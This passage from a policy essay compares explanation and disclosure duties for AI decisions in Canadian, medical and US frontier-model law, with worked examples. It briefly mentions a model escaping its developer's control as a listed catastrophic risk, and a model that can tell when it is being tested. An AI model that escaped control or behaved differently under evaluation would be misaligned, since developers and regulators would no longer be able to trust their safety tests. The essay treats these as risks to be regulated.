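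Two of the problems are largely new. First, a lender cannot escape the duty to give reasons by deciding that its model played only a minor part, but New York's employers can do something very similar. Second, under most of the new laws, though not Colorado's, only people who ask for an explanation receive one. If people request explanations as rarely as refused borrowers in the 1992 study requested their credit reports, most people entitled to one under the GDPR or Quebec's law will never receive it.

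## How explanation duties for advanced AI could be tiered

Many laws on automated decisions impose a duty to explain only above a single threshold. For example, an employer must explain why it rejected someone only if its software played a large enough part in the decision. A tiered mandate raises the duty in steps, so its designers have to choose what moves a system up a step and what the organisation using it must then do.

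Tiers are usually based on stakes, since losing a disability benefit matters more than losing a parking permit. A law can also base them on audience, so that a patient gets a few sentences and a regulator gets the test results, or on capability, so that extra duties apply to a model that could help someone build a weapon, whatever people normally use it for. Higher tiers can require more detail, stronger proof that the organisation's statements are true, or a check by an outsider. The choice among these requirements matters because a bank that gives six reasons for a refusal instead of three has provided more detail, but the applicant has no better grounds for believing it.

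### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government has had a tiered duty since 2019. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department that wants software to make or support decisions about people must first assign the system to one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. The table shows some of the duties in the April 2023 version.

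| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A general one, published | An individual one for each refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Who may make the final decision | The system | The system | A person | A person |
| Who must approve the system | Nobody | Nobody | The department's top official | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

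An individual explanation must describe in plain language the data, the criteria, the system's output and the principal factors behind the refusal. This requirement doesn't become more demanding above Level II. At the higher levels, though, more people have to examine the system, and the department must publish how it works, what data trained it and what any reviews found. These measures give someone refused by a Level IV system more reason to trust the explanation than someone refused by a Level II system.

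The government has since amended the directive. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a refusal letter describe how the system reached its output, for example by giving the weights of certain factors, and how officers used that output, neither of which an American lender has to describe.

A department finds its system's level by filling in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The level rises at roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of that total. Only 60 of the points come from questions about the decision and its impact. A system with the worst possible answers to all of those questions and no other points would score 36%, which is Level II, where software can refuse people without a human making the final decision. A system with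 no points on those questions but the worst answers about its data, its design and the project would score 64%, which is Level III. Real systems are unlikely to score so unevenly, but the "impact level" combines stakes and technical risk.

The questionnaire can also reward ignorance, because staff who don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. Suppose a system deserves 90 points, or 53%, which is Level III. If its staff don't know the answers to questions worth six of those points, it scores just under 50% and drops to Level II. (The same instruction makes sense for the 41 questions about safeguards, where a low score earns the department less credit.)

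Departments must publish their results, so outsiders can spot an implausible score. Under the 2024 proposals, the expert reviewers would also have checked the questionnaire. But only systems at Level II or above need a review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. If a department wrongly scores a system as Level I, a reviewer may never get the chance to notice the mistake.

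Even when staff have the right level, they still don't know how good an explanation has to be. According to openparliament.ca, Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told parliamentarians that people trying to follow it wanted to know what standard they had to meet and that nobody had developed one. Canada's requirement for a "meaningful explanation" lacks a quality standard, as does ECOA's requirement for "specific reasons".

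### Consent, notification or neither

A hospital patient might encounter dozens of AI tools in a single stay, which makes it hard to seek consent for each one. But in recent surveys, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025). These figures suggest that the use of AI could be material under the reasonable-patient standard. Yet doctors don't usually mention the software that reads a patient's electrocardiogram, though that software also affects treatment.

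According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu think that disclosing every AI tool would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust. Their proposal, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025, would have hospitals consider how likely a tool is to cause physical harm and how much the patient could do about it if told. Hospitals would need the patient's consent for tools that score high on both, and would have to notify the patient about tools that score high on only one. They would not have to disclose the rest. An AI-drafted email to a patient would require notification, because a patient who knows that AI drafted it may be more likely to question something odd in it.

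*Consent All the Way Down*, a critique from Stanford Law School, criticizes how this framework measures risk. Mello and colleagues count only the errors that a human reviewer would miss, though they admit that reviewers tend to defer to software. The measured risk therefore depends heavily on the share of errors reviewers are assumed to catch. Suppose a tool makes a dangerous error in 20 of every 1,000 cases. If doctors catch 90% of the errors, two reach patients and the hospital might reasonably call the tool low-risk, but if doctors catch only half, ten reach patients.

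The critique also finds a tension in the framework, which excuses hospitals from some disclosures because patients are overloaded but relies on a patient's daughter to log in and check an AI-written nursing note for mistakes. Hospitals may also be unable to sort AI tools by risk. In a 2025 survey by the CHIME Foundation, only 8% of healthcare organisations were "very confident" that they could identify emerging AI risks. A hospital that cannot measure a tool's risk will be tempted to put it in the group that requires no action.

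A simple fix would be to reverse the default and require hospitals to notify patients unless they have evidence that a tool is safe. Hospitals would no longer benefit from not checking a tool's safety, but at first they would send a great many notices. The notices could also do some harm. Patients rated AI-drafted messages as more empathetic than doctors' own, then lowered their ratings after learning where the messages came from, so some patients may turn down help that would have been good for them. The critique accepts this drawback and favors having expert intermediaries evaluate AI on patients' behalf. Such intermediaries don't yet exist in health care, so this is not yet a concrete plan.

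### Layers for different readers

A law can also require several explanations of the same system. The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri have proposed basing layered explanations on the risk assessments that the GDPR already requires. The layers would cover the system as a whole, its effects on groups, and individual decisions. The group layer could show unequal effects on men and women, which don't show up in a letter explaining a decision to one person.

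The Dutch data protection authority takes a related approach in draft guidelines. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, organisations should volunteer a general explanation, usually before the decision, that includes all the types of personal data they may use and the overall weight of the factors. The explanation of a particular decision would then give the person's own data and the weights applied in that case. Someone who kept the first explanation could compare the two and ask about any difference.

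### What the largest AI developers must publish

California, New York and Illinois have tiered laws for frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The tier depends on the computing power used in training and the size of the company, regardless of how the model is used. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which applies from 1 January 2027, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

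A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model. A smaller company's report needs only seven basic items, including the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also publish and follow a framework for deciding when a model is dangerous, reducing the danger and protecting the model from theft. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

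All of this is system disclosure, and it varies by audience. The public can read the framework and the summaries. State officials also receive confidential summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally, normally every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), the core of SB 53, is very similar, but it requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. A company could truthfully say that it approaches security by following industry best practice, and New York's wording gives officials a better argument for rejecting such boilerplate. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable ones made in good faith. Both also let companies black out trade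 secrets if they describe what they removed and why.

California's legislators chose disclosure after the governor vetoed a tougher bill in 2024. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls SB 53 "very light-touch". New York's legislators softened their law before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. They also defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power, so a company with revenue of $400 million would owe the public only the seven basic items, however dangerous its model. It would still have to report critical incidents to the state, but the act's section on civil penalties mentions only large developers.

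Illinois adds an outside check. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that, from 2028, large developers must pay for an annual independent audit, with rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest and on publishing the report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to verifying them.

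How much the audits reveal will depend on what the developers promise. Illinois requires an "independent audit of compliance" (the act, quoted in DLA Piper, 2026), but each developer writes the framework it must comply with. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that scores above a stated level on a biological weapons test, and another promises to consider expert advice before release. An auditor could catch the first breaking its promise, while the second would pass if it had met with experts, whatever they advised. The audit therefore gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to make its framework vaguer. Members of the public also cannot sue over a poor framework, because only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

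### Five lessons from the clinic

Menon and colleagues draw five lessons for AI from how doctors communicate with patients. The lessons come from discussion and reading, so they are informed advice rather than experimental findings.

Explaining a decision shows respect for the people it affects, even if they can do little about it. Menon and colleagues still advise lawmakers to state what an explanation is for. *Patient Consent and The Right to Notice and Explanation of AI Systems* (2024) identifies three purposes in medicine: notifying patients about their care, educating them and building trust, and meeting the standard for informed consent. These purposes can conflict. The patients who gave lower ratings to the AI-drafted messages were better informed but less trusting.

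The second lesson is that explanations should be selective. People often trust numbers they don't understand, even when they have technical training, so a long list of figures can make them too confident. A single relevant fact may help more. For example, a judge might wrongly assume that a risk score reflects the severity of the crime, and one sentence could correct that.

Third, rules work better alongside professional norms, because people can follow a rule to the letter and still defeat its purpose. Menon and colleagues suggest that outside bodies ask developers for evidence that users understand their explanations, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug manufacturers. This lesson is the most useful of the five for designing a tier, because it lets the top tier require evidence of understanding instead of just longer explanations.

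The fourth lesson is to revise the rules regularly. American rules on communicating with people in medical research had some flaws from the start, yet they stayed in operation for forty years.

The last is to explain routinely, including when the outcome is good, so that people don't hear about AI only after it fails. This could help a borrower whose loan was approved at a high interest rate discover an error she would otherwise have missed. But it would also add greatly to the notices that people already ignore. Letting approved applicants look up their explanation online would probably achieve much of the benefit with fewer notices.

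### Whether the comparison holds

The case for basing AI explanation duties on those in credit and medical law depends on three premises: that people affected by AI are in much the same position as credit applicants and patients, that we know why the older duties worked or failed, and that a tiered duty can supply whatever they lacked.

The first premise is true of only some uses of AI. A doctor can notice that a patient looks confused and explain again. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, and more patiently than most surgeons, but it can't lose a licence, and no colleagues hear what it tells people. Its statements about its own reasoning are also unreliable.

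That unreliability weakens the analogy to credit more than the analogy to medicine. A surgeon only has to justify her advice, but a lender must report the factors it actually used, and for some models those factors may be unknowable. Lawmakers who expect models to stay opaque therefore have a reason to prefer rules modeled on medical consent.

Neither version was designed for an AI agent, a system that acts on someone's behalf over many steps. Suppose an agent runs a small company's purchasing and makes 2,000 decisions a day. The owner would need nearly three hours a day to read the explanations, even at five seconds each. Tiering by the stakes of each decision would also place almost everything the agent does in the lowest tier. Even so, if each decision had a one in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, she could expect a serious harm about every five days.

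Medicine offers a partial answer, because patients consent to an operation as a whole rather than to each step. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), one of the early cases that Menon and colleagues cite, a surgeon had permission to operate on a woman's right ear but operated on her left. The agent's owner could likewise approve a scope in advance, such as ordering from known suppliers up to a monthly limit, and the agent would need further approval to go beyond it. The tier would then depend on how much the agent could spend or damage in total without that approval. The agent would also need to keep a record of its actions, mainly for whoever investigates when something goes wrong.

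The second premise has less support than it appears to. There is good evidence that many notices and consent discussions are poor, but much less about why. Weak checking is the best-supported explanation for bad credit notices, since the car lenders tested their reasons only after examiners told them to. It is less clear why doctors became so much more candid about cancer between 1961 and 1977. If the main cause was a change in the profession's culture, a legislature that copied consent law into AI law would get the paperwork without the culture that made it effective.

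Medical practice offers some evidence on the third premise. Menon and colleagues note that patients receive more information when the risk of harm is higher. Chemotherapy for advanced cancer must be near the top of any such scale, yet the extra detail was not enough for most patients in the large American study to understand that the treatment was very unlikely to cure them. For the riskiest drugs and devices, a regulator also reviews the written information before the product goes on sale. This review makes the information more likely to be true, though it doesn't guarantee that patients understand it.

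Tiers also give every organisation near a boundary a reason to describe its system as slightly less important than it is. A uniform duty avoids this problem. An American lender, for example, must give reasons whether it refuses a $500 card or a $500,000 mortgage, so it gains nothing by arguing that the refusal was minor.

### Proof of performance instead of explanation

Some people would answer that high stakes call for proof that a system works, and that explanations are a distraction. Most patients would rather have an opaque system that leads to one death in 1,000 operations than a perfectly explained one that leads to five. As Menon and colleagues point out, medicine largely accepts this reasoning for drugs, which regulators approve because randomised trials show they work.

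Explanations can also do harm. O'Shaughnessy reviews evidence that they are often inaccurate, that small changes in the input can alter them, and that they can give a false impression that a system is robust or free of bias. Explanations can leave individuals with the work of getting bad decisions corrected. If a tiered law makes companies spend their limited safety budgets on explanations, the decisions themselves may get worse even as the letters explaining them become clearer.

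This argument is convincing about what should justify using a system, but much weaker as a reason to drop explanations altogether. A model that makes the right decision 99% of the time will make 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, and its high average accuracy doesn't help the people those mistakes affect. For example, a refused applicant whose file contains a stranger's debts needs to know that debt was the reason.

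Lenders also can't measure all of their mistakes. They find out whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether refused applicants would have. Performance figures will miss many wrongful refusals unless the lender approves some applicants it considers risky as an experiment.

Catastrophic risks are hard to rule out by testing because it takes so many trials to show that a failure is very rare. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% shows that after n trials without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. A hospital could use 3,000 cases without a certain complication to show that a tool causes it in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. Showing that a model helps with a weapon in fewer than one in a million attempts would take three million trials in which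 it gave no such help, and the trials would have to resemble what a determined attacker would try. Even those results are harder to trust if the model can tell when it is being tested. Developers and auditors therefore need other evidence, including evidence about how the model reaches its answers.

Good performance also doesn't show that a recommendation fits what a patient wants. A system could be right that surgery gives a man the best chance of living ten more years, but he might care more about avoiding incontinence.

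Bank supervisors have tried to combine the two approaches. According to O'Shaughnessy, the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk asked banks to check models against outcomes and cautioned that "any single test is rarely sufficient". O'Shaughnessy thinks explanation methods fit well there as one inconclusive piece of evidence among several. An independent expert inside a bank can use an explanation that would be too technical or uncertain to send to an applicant.

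### One model, three uses

Suppose a large developer trains a frontier model, and the public, a bank and a hospital all use it. Under New York's law, the developer must publish its framework and its summaries of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers, so the bank and the hospital have no duties under the law. The developer's reports therefore describe the model but do not cover any particular loan or operation.

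The table sketches how a tiered law could cover all three uses. It goes well beyond what the law now requires.

| Use | What the duty would require | Who would check | Likely boilerplate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | Published accuracy tests by subject, and warnings that fit the question | An outside auditor with its own questions | "AI can make mistakes" under every answer |
| Recommending a loan refusal | Principal reasons with the applicant's own figures, tested on the model | Bank staff, then a federal examiner | "Our assessment of your overall profile" |
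| Advising on surgery | Risks, alternatives, the surgeon's own reasons and the system's record | A regulator before use, then hospital inspectors | "Your care team may use AI" |

For the first use, answering questions, the duty to explain has to depend on the subject. A woman who asks the model what a credit inquiry is hardly needs an explanation of how it produced the answer. But she may next ask whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner, which could cause dangerous bleeding. The developer can't know in advance which question she will ask, so a law that put all question answering in the lowest tier would require too little for some answers. A warning that these two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding would be more useful to her than a standard line about mistakes that appears under both answers.

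For the loan, the bank could test the model's stated reason by changing one fact at a time. It would need to run each version several times, because language models can answer the same request differently. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 18 of 20 runs and gives her low income as the reason. The bank then raises her income by half, changes nothing else, and still gets 17 refusals in 20 runs, so income evidently made little difference. If changing only her occupation cuts refusals to four of 20, the letter should list "type of occupation" as a reason. An examiner could repeat this test for a sample of refusals. The test would also expose boilerplate, since a phrase about her overall profile names no specific fact that the bank or examiner could change.

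A loan officer who makes the final decision would have to record her reasons before seeing the draft letter. Otherwise, the bank could not tell whether her reasons matched the model's.

AI that advises surgeons would fall in the most demanding tier, though patients might get the fewest technical details. A patient needs to know the risks, the alternatives and the surgeon's reasons for recommending the operation. A short statement about the AI could add whether the surgeon agreed with its advice and how patients in a trial fared when surgeons used it and when they didn't. The regulator would see the full trial, and could refuse to let hospitals use the system if no trial had been done.

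American law is far from this. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke largely agrees with Cohen's 2020 view that doctors may not have to disclose AI in most cases. Under Mello and colleagues' framework, the hospital might have to seek the man's consent to use the model, since the stakes are high and he can refuse. But if the hospital assumed that the surgeon would catch the model's errors, it could class the risk as low and only notify him.

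A notification could easily end up among the forms that patients sign on arrival. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* calls this "front-door consent", because patients must accept the terms or go without care at that clinic, and they rarely read or understand what they sign. A sentence about AI in those forms would cover every tool in the building, and the man would have signed it before anyone had recommended surgery. An inspector would find his paperwork complete, but she would have to ask him to learn whether he knew that a model had helped to recommend his operation.
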